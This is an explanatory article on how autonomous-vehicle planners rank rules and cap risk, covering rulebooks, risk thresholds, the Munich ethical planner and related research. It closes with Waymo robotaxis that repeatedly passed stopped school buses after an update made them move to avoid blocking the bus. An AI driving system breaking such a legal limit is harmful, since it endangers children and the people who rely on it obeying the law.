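The choice of priorities matters most when the car is certain to crash. In another nuTonomy experiment, the planner's input showed two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane. Both were moving towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s, and the team limited its braking to 3.5 m/s², too little to stop in time. At 8 m/s² it could have stopped in under 6 metres.

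The violation score was the car's expected speed at impact. When one rule covered all collisions, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. The team then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding collisions caused by others. With this rulebook, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. By the figures given, the impact speed would be about 4.1 m/s.

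Under the second rulebook, the car therefore accepts a harder impact to avoid being at fault. Because the priority is strict, even a gentle bump for which the car is to blame counts as worse than a crash at any speed for which a third party is to blame. Censi and colleagues say that this example fully captures Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but it captures only the attention to blame and omits the safe distances and required responses.

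### When a tiny risk outranks everything below it

A rulebook of this kind compares trajectories whose outcomes are known, but while a car is still planning, the outcomes are uncertain. Strict priority then faces an objection that the philosopher Michael Huemer raised in "Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk" (2010), that a tiny risk of violating a higher rule can override everything below it.

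Suppose the most important rule for the sample road counts the seconds that the car drives faster than 35 mph in heavy pedestrian traffic, and a lower-ranked rule counts travel time. Light traffic turns heavy at the midpoint with probability $\varepsilon$, and the car keeps the same speed throughout. At 45 mph, the second half of the road takes 120 seconds, so the expected violation is $120\varepsilon$ seconds. At 35 mph, the expected violation is zero, so the car chooses 35 mph however small $\varepsilon$ is, even though the trip takes 68.6 seconds longer, as it does under a list of forbidden states.

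Strict priority goes further than such a list, because the top rule also determines the choice between two options that both carry some risk. Almost every way of driving has some chance of causing a collision, and two options rarely have exactly the same chance. The collision rule would then determine nearly every choice, and the rules about lanes, comfort and punctuality would rarely matter.

### A threshold for each rule

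One of the designers of the original rulebook has since proposed an answer. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a *risk measure* $\rho_r$, which turns the possible violations into one number, and a *threshold* $\gamma_r$. Only the part above the threshold counts:

$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau)=\max\{\rho_r(r_\tau)-\gamma_r,\ 0\}.$$

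Here $\tau$ is the path the car plans to take, and $r_\tau$ is the resulting violation, which depends on what other people do. The risk measure can be the average violation or the worst possible one. It can also be the *value at risk*, a level that the violation stays within in, say, 99.9 percent of cases, or the *conditional value at risk*, roughly the average violation in the remaining 0.1 percent. Developers can choose a different measure for each rule.

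Options below the threshold tie on that rule, so the car can use the less important rules to choose between them. On the sample road, a one-second threshold on the expected violation lets the car drive at 45 mph in light traffic as long as the chance of a crowd is no more than 1 in 120.

The threshold solves the problem for very small risks but not for small differences. If the chance of a crowd is 0.9 percent, the expected violation is 1.08 seconds, which exceeds the threshold by only 0.08 seconds but still outranks the 68.6 seconds that the car would save. The car's behaviour now changes suddenly at a point the developer chose instead of at zero, which is an improvement because the developer can put that point where the risk starts to matter. The threshold also applies separately to each planned path, so a commuter's car could use the same allowance outside the same school every morning.

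Wongpiromsarn proves that the new rules still form a rulebook, so preferences can't be circular. If another path is less risky than the chosen one under some rule, the chosen path must be less risky under another rule that isn't less important, so an engineer can always give a reason for the choice. Existing planning algorithms for rulebooks work without modification, but only if the risk measure is an average and the violations add up along the path.

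### Pedestrians 25 metres ahead

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s on a two-lane road, with a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a 98 percent chance that nobody steps into the road and a 0.1 percent chance that someone does, regardless of how the car behaves. There is a 0.9 percent chance that someone takes any slowing as a sign that the car is yielding and crosses, and a 1 percent chance that someone crosses only if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s².

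The car has four options:

| Option | Chance of collision | Speed at collision | Deviation from lane | Speed lost | Discomfort score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going at 15 m/s | 0.1% | 15 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow down at 1 m/s² | 1% | 13.2 m/s | 0 | 1.77 m/s | 0 |
| Brake at 4.5 m/s² to a stop | 0 | – | 0 | 15 m/s | 12.25 |
| Keep going and move over 1 m | 0 | – | 1 m | 0 | 0 |

Avoiding collisions with pedestrians ranks first, and its violation score is the square of the speed at impact. Lane keeping ranks second. Passenger comfort and helping traffic flow both rank below lane keeping but are not ranked against each other.

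If the car slows down gently instead of keeping going, a collision is ten times as likely and only slightly less severe. The expected violation rises from 0.225 to 1.75.

Which option wins depends on the limit for the collision rule and on whether the lane-keeping rule tolerates a deviation of 1 metre:

| Limit on collisions | No tolerance for leaving the lane | 1 m tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at most 0.1% | Keep going | Keep going or move over |
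| Chance below 0.1% | Brake to a stop | Move over |
| None above 13.2 m/s, however unlikely | Slow down gently | Move over |

If a 0.1 percent chance of collision is acceptable, continuing breaks no rule. Under a stricter limit, only braking or moving over keeps the collision risk acceptable, and the choice between them depends on the tolerance for leaving the lane. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no option is best under every choice of risk measure and threshold.

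The last row shows that planning for the worst case is not always cautious. A worst-case measure depends only on how bad the worst collision would be, not on its probability. If the threshold lies between the two options' squared impact speeds, 175 and 225, a planner using this measure therefore picks the option more likely to hit someone.

The limits also make the car's behavior depend on how many people are nearby. If a second, similar group doubles the chance that someone steps out regardless, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, a car with a limit of 0.1 percent is no longer allowed to keep going. If it must also stay in its lane, it brakes to a stop.

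Braking is less safe than the table suggests, because the car needs exactly 25 metres to stop. If the brakes act a tenth of a second late, it reaches the pedestrians at 3.7 m/s, and hard braking has raised the chance that someone is in the road to 2 percent. The expected violation is then 0.27, worse than if the car had kept going. The example also leaves out oncoming traffic. In the Romanian incident that inspired it, a Tesla swerved into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road, and hit an oncoming car.

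### Traffic rules as timed conditions

Planners need rules in a form that software can check. *Signal temporal logic* is a language for conditions on quantities that change over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "once in the last two seconds". It also assigns a number to how far a trajectory satisfies or violates each condition. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) ranks 12 conditions written in this language. Staying within the vehicle's physical limits comes first and avoiding collisions second. Making way for an ambulance ranks above keeping a safe distance, which ranks above staying in lane and obeying the speed limit. Keeping to the schedule comes last.

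The language lets a rule depend on recent events. The safe-distance rule, for example, doesn't apply for about two seconds after another vehicle cuts in, which gives the car time to restore the gap without violating the rule.

The number for each condition has to reflect both how large a violation is and how long it lasts. In one simulated scene, a measure based only on time made the car drive off the road and never return to its lane. A measure based only on distance gave the same value to a car that returned to its lane and one that stayed outside, as long as their largest deviations were equal. Halder and colleagues therefore combined the two measures.

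They also found that strict priority is too sensitive even without uncertainty. Suppose one trajectory violates the higher rule by 3.005 and the lower rule by 100, and another violates them by 3.006 and 2. A planner using strict priority picks the first, because any difference on the higher rule, even 0.001, makes the lower rule irrelevant. They therefore group each rule's violations into intervals and treat values in the same interval as equal. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might then count the same, while exceeding it by 10 km/h counts as worse.

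Intervals also make the ranking easier to compute. In one example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle, and avoiding collisions outranks making progress, which outranks lane keeping. Violations are graded from 0 to 3 for lane keeping, 0 to 6 for progress and 0 to 1 for collision. The planner adds the lane-keeping level, 4 times the progress level and 32 times the collision level. The two lower rules can add up to at most 27, so they can't outweigh a collision. Overtaking and returning to the lane scores 5, staying in the lane behind the vehicle scores 20, and a trajectory with a collision scores 48. A weighted sum can therefore express a strict ranking if each rule has a smallest possible violation and violations of the lower rules have a maximum.

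The intervals also have sharp cutoffs, since values as close as 3.005 and 3.006 may fall on opposite sides of a boundary. In their traffic tests, Halder and colleagues gave the collision rule only two levels, so the planner treated a light bump and a fatal crash as equally bad. They note that other choices are possible, and a rule about hitting people surely needs more levels.

They tested the planner in interactive traffic with a left turn at a busy intersection. An ambulance approached from behind, vehicles with priority approached from both sides, and an impatient driver was waiting to go. The car moved right to let the ambulance pass, returned to its lane and planned to cross. The impatient driver then cut in front, so the car braked hard and followed. The car's response was reasonable, but the planner hadn't predicted the cut-in, because it predicts that everyone else will keep their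 present velocity.

The team also ran 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes. Their planner took 0.38 seconds on average. The usual method, which optimises one rule at a time without making any higher rule worse, took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3 percent of scenarios. Even 0.38 seconds is too slow for the intersection test, where the car needed a new plan every 0.2 seconds.

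Halder and colleagues intend the planner to take over only when other planners can't find a trajectory that satisfies every rule. Because it then breaks rules deliberately, they want a human operator or an automatic checker to approve the manoeuvre first, much as German law involves a technical supervisor. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

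### Ranked rules ten times a second

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster planner from the truck-automation company TORC Robotics that does not enforce strict priority between rules. The planner groups nine kinds of rule into four tiers: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. It squares each tier's violation and multiplies the results by 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1 respectively. It then minimises the total, together with smaller terms for effort and smoothness, and replans ten times a second.

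Squaring greatly reduces the penalty for tiny violations. Breaking the road-edge condition by 3 cm for one time step adds a penalty of 90,000, while driving 1 m/s over the speed limit for the same time adds 100,000. The planner would therefore cut 3 cm into its safety margin at the road edge before it would speed by that amount. This avoids Huemer's problem, since a negligible violation of a higher rule no longer overrides everything else. But the planner can now violate a rule in a higher tier, even the tier that contains collision avoidance, if the gain in a lower tier is large enough. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that the weights favor the higher tiers but don't guarantee their priority.

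The planner was tested on 150 scenes recorded by Waymo, mostly complex ones, in a simulator where other vehicles react to the car. With a limit of 90 milliseconds on computing time, the median plan took 28 milliseconds and the slowest took 104. The planner's average compliance rate across 16 safety and traffic rules was 93.6 percent, compared with 93.7 percent for a replay of the human driver's recorded path. Two simpler planners scored 91.8 and 91.5 percent.

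The average combines gains and losses. The car did better than the replay at keeping its following distance, by 2.6 percentage points, but worse at staying off non-traversable surfaces, by 2.9 points, and at obeying the speed limit, by 2.3 points. In a test of ranked rules, gains on one rule shouldn't cancel losses on another, because a ranking is meant to prevent such trades.

To test whether the ranking itself helped, the team gave all four tiers the same weight. The car's average shortfall relative to the replay grew from 0.04 to 0.91 points. With every tier raised to the highest weight, the shortfall was 1.03 points, so treating every rule strictly didn't make up for losing the ranking. These differences are small, however, and both larger shortfalls fall within the ranked version's 95 percent confidence interval, which runs from a shortfall of 1.07 points to an advantage of 0.52.

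The planner records which conditions it relaxes, so an engineer can check them afterwards. It relaxed the condition for following the route in about 17 percent of time steps, the road-edge condition in 4.9 percent, the collision condition in 2.5 percent and the speed limit in 1.6 percent. Hajieghrary and colleagues interpret these figures as reflecting the intended ranking. But route-following and the speed limit are both in the second tier, and the planner relaxed the speed limit less often than either safety condition. The frequencies also depend on how often each condition is hard to satisfy, so they are weak evidence about priority.

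As the number of road users within 30 metres of the recorded car rose, the difference in safety and regulatory compliance between the car and the human driver stayed about the same. The car's path resembled the human's more closely in dense scenes, because crowded roads leave few workable paths. In a scene with 290 vehicles, the car chose a different gap from the human driver and complied slightly better, by 0.4 points.

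Matching the replay is a modest achievement, because the replayed car can't react when the simulated traffic does something new. Even the recorded human path met the evaluator's standard for following distance only 86 percent of the time, and for sideways clearance only 55 percent. The evaluator also counts as compliance any time when a rule doesn't apply. The planner has no term for stop signs or for yielding at crosswalks, yet it scored 98.8 and 93.9 percent on them, partly because the scenes rarely tested those rules.

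## A trajectory planner with a cap on risk

A planner that adds up weighted violations, like TORC's, can accept more danger to one person if that reduces other violations enough. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) restricts such trades with a *maximum acceptable risk*. The car may exceed this cap only if every available trajectory would exceed it.

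### A risk for each person

Every tenth of a second, the planner generates candidate trajectories for the next two seconds. It starts from a reference path along the lane, then varies how far the car moves sideways from that path and what speed it reaches. In his dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Geisslinger reports that looking further ahead took more computing time without a significant improvement.

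A neural network then predicts where other road users will be. It uses up to two seconds of their past movement and a map of the lanes to estimate each one's most likely position at each future moment, with a bell-shaped spread of probability around it. The planner calculates the collision probability $p$ from how much of this spread overlaps the car's planned position.

It also estimates the *harm* $H$ of each possible collision on a scale from 0 to 1, based mainly on how abruptly each party's speed would change. If A and B collide at an angle $\alpha$, their speeds $v$ determine the relative speed $v_{\text{rel}}$, and their masses $m$ determine how much of it A undergoes as a change:

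$$v_{\text{rel}}^2=v_A^2-2v_Av_B\cos\alpha+v_B^2,\qquad \Delta v_A=v_{\text{rel}}\,\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}.$$

The lighter party's speed therefore changes more. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary cyclist at 10 m/s, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by 0.6 m/s. A curve fitted to American crash records converts each change in speed into a probability of serious injury, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people. The estimate ignores property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender.

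A person's *risk* from trajectory $u$ is the highest value that probability times harm reaches during the two seconds:

$$R_i(u)=\max_t\, p_i(u,t)\,H_i(u,t).$$

The planner takes the maximum rather than the sum because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments aren't independent.

### Sorting the candidates

The planner sorts the candidates into four *validity classes*, from worst to best:

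1. The car physically can't follow the trajectory.
2. The trajectory leads to a collision.
3. The trajectory exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, $R_{\max}$.
4. The trajectory is valid.

The car picks from the best class that contains at least one trajectory. Among valid trajectories, it minimises a weighted sum of costs for risk, lost time and discomfort. If none is valid, it considers only the cost for risk.

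An older example shows why a weighted sum may need a cap. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2020) describes a Google patent in which a car is stuck behind a truck that blocks its view of the traffic light. The car could move left to see better. The patent gives being hit by an oncoming vehicle a weight of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01 percent, so this risk adds 2 to the sum. Interfering with a planned right turn adds 50, or 25 times as much as the risk of the crash.

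Geisslinger shows the effect of the cap with a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. The further the car falls below its target speed, the more risk the weighted sum allows it to take, so without a cap it overtakes. With $R_{\max}=10^{-7}$, it stays behind the scooter, even though it has no rule about overtaking. The car looks two seconds ahead, and with only one second it couldn't properly assess the risk of overtaking.

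### Four principles in one cost

The cost for risk combines four principles. With $n$ road users, including the car, they are:

$$J_B=\frac1n\sum_i R_i,\qquad J_E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|,$$

$$J_M=\Bigl(\max_i H_i\Bigr)^{\gamma},\qquad J_R=\sum_i r_iR_i .$$

$J_B$ is the average risk, so minimising it gives the lowest total. $J_E$ is the average difference between two people's risks, so minimising it favours an equal distribution. $J_M$ depends only on the greatest possible harm, however unlikely, to protect the worst-off. The exponent $\gamma\ge1$ scales this value down to a range similar to the other costs.

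$J_R$ reduces the weight given to people who are responsible for the danger. Each road user's share of responsibility, $r_i$, is at least 0 and below 1. To assign it, the planner works out the area each road user could reach without breaking traffic rules. If a cyclist could be hit only outside that area, the cyclist is responsible for avoiding the collision. Motor vehicles always carry a small share of responsibility because of the danger they bring to the road.

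Geisslinger combines the four as

$$J_{\text{Risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-\frac{w_B}{n}J_R .$$

The 2022 paper subtracts $w_BJ_R$ without dividing by $n$. With three road users, $J_B$ includes a third of each person's risk. If someone is half responsible, the last term subtracts half of that person's risk, so the car's cost falls when it puts that person in more danger. Dividing by $n$ corrects this.

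The equality term can also favor trajectories that add risk without benefiting anyone. If the safest person's risk rises slightly and nothing else changes, $J_E$ falls by twice as much as $J_B$ rises. With equal weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues used in their simulation, the planner would therefore favor the trajectory that puts that person at higher risk.

The dissertation instead takes its weights from an online survey. In each of nine questions, participants chose between two ways of distributing risk between two other people. The average weights from 247 participants were 53 percent for minimizing total risk, 12 percent for equality and 35 percent for protecting the worst-off. With these weights, raising the safest person's risk no longer improves a trajectory's score, at least if that person isn't responsible for the danger. Most participants were men in their twenties and Germans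 were overrepresented, so the weights don't represent society's view.

### Two ways past a cyclist

Suppose a car has to pass between a cyclist on its right and a van on its left. In this made-up example, a collision with the cyclist would cause the cyclist a harm of 0.5 and the car's passenger none. A collision with the van would cause both the passenger and the van driver a harm of 0.2. The car can stay close to the cyclist or close to the van:

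| | Close to the cyclist | Close to the van |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hitting the cyclist | 0.24% | 0.10% |
| Chance of hitting the van | 0.05% | 0.45% |
| Cyclist's risk, per 10,000 | 12 | 5 |
| Passenger's risk, per 10,000 | 1 | 9 |
| Van driver's risk, per 10,000 | 1 | 9 |
| Total risk, per 10,000 | 14 | 23 |

Passing close to the cyclist has the lower total risk and, under the survey weights, the lower cost for risk, even though it distributes the risk less equally. But if nobody's risk may exceed 10 in 10,000, the cyclist's risk of 12 in 10,000 makes that trajectory invalid, so the car passes close to the van.

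The cap keeps the cyclist from bearing a high risk so that two other people can be safer, but it raises the three people's total risk by 64 percent. Someone who cares only about the number of injuries would reject the cap here. It is easier to defend on the view that each person has a claim not to face more than a certain risk, whatever others gain.

### When every trajectory exceeds the cap

Lowering the cap from 10 to 8 raises the cyclist's risk from 5 to 12. Neither trajectory is valid under the lower cap, because passing close to the van would expose the passenger and the van driver to a risk of 9 each. The planner therefore compares all the trajectories by their cost for risk, regardless of how far each exceeds the cap, and selects the one that passes close to the cyclist.

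A developer could avoid this by making the car minimise the largest excess over the cap. The car would then pass close to the van, exceeding the cap by 1 instead of 4. Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks also count only the part of a risk above its threshold.

The planner always returns a trajectory, whereas the linear program for a car with forbidden states may have no solution. Ignoring lost time and discomfort is also sensible in an emergency. But the cap is a strong preference rather than a guarantee, so an engineer has to record how often the car exceeds it.

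### Choosing the level

The group's companion paper, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), justifies a cap by weighing risks against benefits, as regulators do for medicines. It also compares autonomous vehicles with other types of mobility and considers how ethical and psychological factors affect whether people accept them. Geisslinger and colleagues see the present safety of human drivers as a first indication of where to set the cap, but expect people to demand much greater safety from a machine. They point out that speed limits already reflect a decision about how much risk to accept in return for mobility.

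Setting $R_{\max}$ from such a comparison requires another step, because the cap applies to two seconds of driving. A million hours contain 1.8 billion two-second periods. If someone faced a risk of $10^{-7}$ in each period, there would be about 180 serious injuries per million hours. Mobileye estimated that human drivers have one *fatal* accident in that time. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a cap that looks tiny may be far too loose if the risk is often close to it.

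### Crowds and uncertain predictions

The number of valid trajectories usually falls as the number of road users rises, because a valid trajectory must keep every person's risk within the cap. If the cap independently ruled out 5 percent of candidate trajectories for each of 20 people, about 36 percent would remain.

For the people in the car, the planner also combines the risks from all possible collisions:

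$$R_{\text{car}}=1-\prod_j(1-R_j).$$

If each nearby vehicle adds a risk of 2 in 10,000, five vehicles bring the total to just below a cap of 10 in 10,000, and a sixth pushes it over.

Uncertain predictions have a similar effect. Suppose the network predicts that a cyclist will stay 2 m clear of the car's side. If the standard deviation of the prediction is 0.5 m, the chance of a collision is about 3 in 100,000. If it is 1 m, the chance is 2.3 percent. With a harm of 0.5, the cyclist's risk rises from 0.16 in 10,000 to 114 in 10,000. A trajectory that was well within the cap then far exceeds it, even though the cyclist may ride the same way as before.

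A car that accepted no risk could hardly move, which roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*. The Munich planner avoids freezing by falling back on the lower validity classes, so the cap on risk may often have no effect in a dense crowd, where it matters most.

The calculated risk can also be too low. The planner accounts for uncertainty about how others will move, but not about whether the sensors have detected them, so a pedestrian the sensors miss has no risk value. Geisslinger notes that the predictions assign some probability to places where a vehicle can't drive, which leads the planner to underestimate the probability of collisions elsewhere. The planner also leaves out collisions between two other road users, even if the car's braking contributes to one.

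### The simulated traffic

The Munich group tested the planner in 2,000 CommonRoad scenes from several countries. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were designed by hand to be dangerous. The other road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so the group couldn't meaningfully test the responsibility principle.

Geisslinger compared the planner using the survey weights with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. He also tested each principle alone. None of these versions had a cap. The table shows the total estimated harm from all collisions:

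| Planner | People in the car | People in other vehicles | Pedestrians, cyclists and similar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Lowest total only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

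Compared with the selfish planner, the survey-weighted planner reduces harm to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users by 1.91. It raises harm to people in the car by 0.51 and to people in other vehicles by 1.07. People in other vehicles therefore bear about two-thirds of the added harm, although Geisslinger describes the change as a shift from vulnerable road users to the car.

Most of the reduction in total harm comes from considering risk at all, since even the selfish planner nearly halves total harm. Combining the principles adds little to simply minimising the total. Protecting only the worst-off does almost as badly as ignoring risk, presumably because that principle disregards how likely a collision is. The group acknowledges that it had little data on accidents, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

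Adding a cap to the survey-weighted planner reduced the harm further, up to a point:

| Cap | Total harm |
|---|---|
| None | 15.21 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 14.13 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 13.32 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 12.00 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 12.73 |

The cap hardly changed how the harm was distributed. Geisslinger attributes the increase at $10^{-6}$ to the simulation's fixed traffic, where slowing down can cause a crash because the vehicles behind don't react. The simulation therefore can't show how a very strict cap would work on a real road.

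The results were less consistent when Geisslinger added a cap to the standard planner. Tightening the cap from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ reduced the share of moments with a risk above $10^{-5}$ from 4 to 3 percent. But the average risk rose slightly, from $7.13\times10^{-5}$ to $7.25\times10^{-5}$, because very high risks became more common. This average was seven times the tighter cap, so most of the risk must come from the moments when the car exceeded that cap.

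The Technical University of Munich had tested the planner only in simulation when it announced the work, and it planned road tests with its research vehicle EDGAR (TUM, 2023). The code is public, and running all the scenes takes about 48 hours with ten parallel processes and a graphics processor, according to TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning* page.

### Extensions and alternatives

*Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) builds on the Munich planner and aims to make its predictions more accurate. Better predictions would let the car use trajectories that uncertainty now rules out, but they wouldn't determine how to distribute the remaining risk.

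Li and Okhrin's ethical risk score combines the same three quantities as the survey-weighted planner. Because their cap applies to the whole score, a low average can still make up for one person's high risk. The Munich cap doesn't allow this as long as a valid trajectory exists.

The choice of risk measure can change the best trajectory in Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks, and it also matters for the Munich cap. Under the Munich cap, a 1 percent chance of a harm of 0.1 counts as the same risk as a 0.1 percent chance of a harm of 1, but a cap on the worst case would treat them differently. Two manufacturers could therefore both announce a limit of 0.001 and sell cars that behave differently, unless a regulator also specified how to measure risk.

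*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes judging trajectories by how well they fit human reasons. This could account for considerations that a risk score leaves out. For example, a cyclist might have good reason to want more room even if the estimated risk is below the cap.

### Should a planner contain ethics at all?

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, object to the idea of machines making ethical decisions. They argue that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding them, so it can't grasp a value such as dignity, and that no set of numbers captures the history and social context people draw on when they deliberate. They add that calling a computer's output an ethical decision encourages people to hold the machine responsible.

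They still think developers have to consider ethics. They imagine a coffee machine that decides whom to serve and gives coffee to young men but never to old women. The machine has no views about age or gender, but people can still see its behaviour as discrimination, so its designers have to constrain it. On this view, machine ethics consists of limits that people impose so that a machine does as little harm as possible.

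The Munich planner is compatible with most of this. Its cap and weights come from people, and the software doesn't have to understand them. The main disagreement is about ordinary driving. Evans and colleagues argue that a car can normally satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, so it needs rules for competing claims only in abnormal situations, such as an unavoidable collision or a risky manoeuvre.

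Geisslinger and colleagues reply that every planner distributes risk, whether or not its developers intended it. A car between a truck and a cyclist has to choose a position in its lane, and moving away from one brings it closer to the other. The simulation supports this reply. The standard planner contained no ethical principle, yet it caused pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people about five times as much harm as the survey-weighted planner. The selfish planner was nearly as safe overall as the survey-weighted one, but it still caused vulnerable people more than twice as much harm. This weakens an answer that defenders of a purely technical approach could give, that the standard planner was simply unsafe.

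Evans and colleagues come close to accepting this point when they describe their own design. They say the car needs clear constraints on the risk it imposes "in all situations", and even in normal driving they add a weight for each road user to the car's reward. The weight depends on the person's *valence*, a measure of how strongly society thinks the car should respond to that person's claim to safety.

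For unavoidable collisions, one of their proposals is to minimise the largest expected harm to any one person, provided that nobody else's expected harm exceeds a danger threshold. The car must also obey the traffic code and may not endanger bystanders, for example by driving onto the pavement. If the car in the earlier example had no valid trajectory, this rule would make it pass close to the van, assuming equal valences and a threshold of at least 9 in 10,000.

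Valences may also depend on age or gender, which the Munich planner excludes by design. Evans and colleagues want valences to reflect factors such as vulnerability rather than popularity, and one of their examples gives special protection to children. German law would rule out this preference because it bans weighing lives by personal characteristics.

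## School buses and stop signs: rules that deployed cars broke

Unlike the car in the simulated city, a car on a public road has to work out what state it is in from its sensors, and it can be wrong. American school bus law is a good test because it works much like a forbidden state. All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended *stop arm*, a stop sign that folds out from the side of the bus, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, have repeatedly broken this rule.

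### Passing stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on 22 September and stopped at the right side of a stopped school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports Waymo's explanation that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle.

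Most of the recorded violations come from Austin, Texas, where the school buses carry cameras. On 20 November 2025, lawyers for the Austin school district (Austin ISD) told Waymo in a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code*, that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times that school year, or about 1.5 times a week. In one case, a student was still in the road. By 5 December the count was 20 in Austin and six in Atlanta. The Austin count later reached 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

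Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. According to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. New software, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way.

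These cars had noticed the bus and were already yielding to it, but they broke the rule because another aim, meant to help the same bus, took priority. Waymo's update stopped the cars from putting that aim first. The filing describes the cars' behaviour but not their code, so we can't tell from it whether Waymo had written the duty to stay put as a strict rule, a high rank or a large weight. It does show how easily a moral limit can fail by accident, since the feature for priority vehicles had not caused this problem before, and a change to the cars' predictions was enough to make them break the law.

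### Did the update work?

Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025. The district complained that five violations had occurred after Waymo's letter of 5 November, but some of those cars may still have been running the old software. Austin's count then rose by five over about two months, which included the winter holidays. The update probably helped, but it didn't end the violations. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one more on 25 March 2026.

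On 9 November 2026, NHTSA said it had opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update had fixed the defect. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the update complete. Austin's counts up to January don't show this, so NHTSA is presumably using later reports or reports from elsewhere. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

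The district had wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars did better around school buses than human drivers, as CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports. The district was asking for a prohibition on violations, while Waymo was defending a low rate of them, which is closer to a tolerance.

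Waymo's comparison with other drivers may be correct. Drivers in Austin now illegally pass stopped school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's cars would commit about 54 in a 36-week school year, or 0.8 percent of that total. Their violation rate would be lower than other drivers' only if they made up more than 0.8 percent of the vehicles that meet a stopped bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how often each Waymo car had met one, which is part of the data needed to check the claim.

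But a car that drives better than humans must still obey the law. Waymo's safety board reviewed how often people pass school buses illegally and still decided to recall the cars. Peña told the broadcaster KSAT that Waymo had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, KSAT, 2025). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman asked when a company should take its cars off the road if it has proof that they commit violations that would get a human driver a ticket. He noted that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

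### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider, so traffic both ways had to stop. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what happened next.

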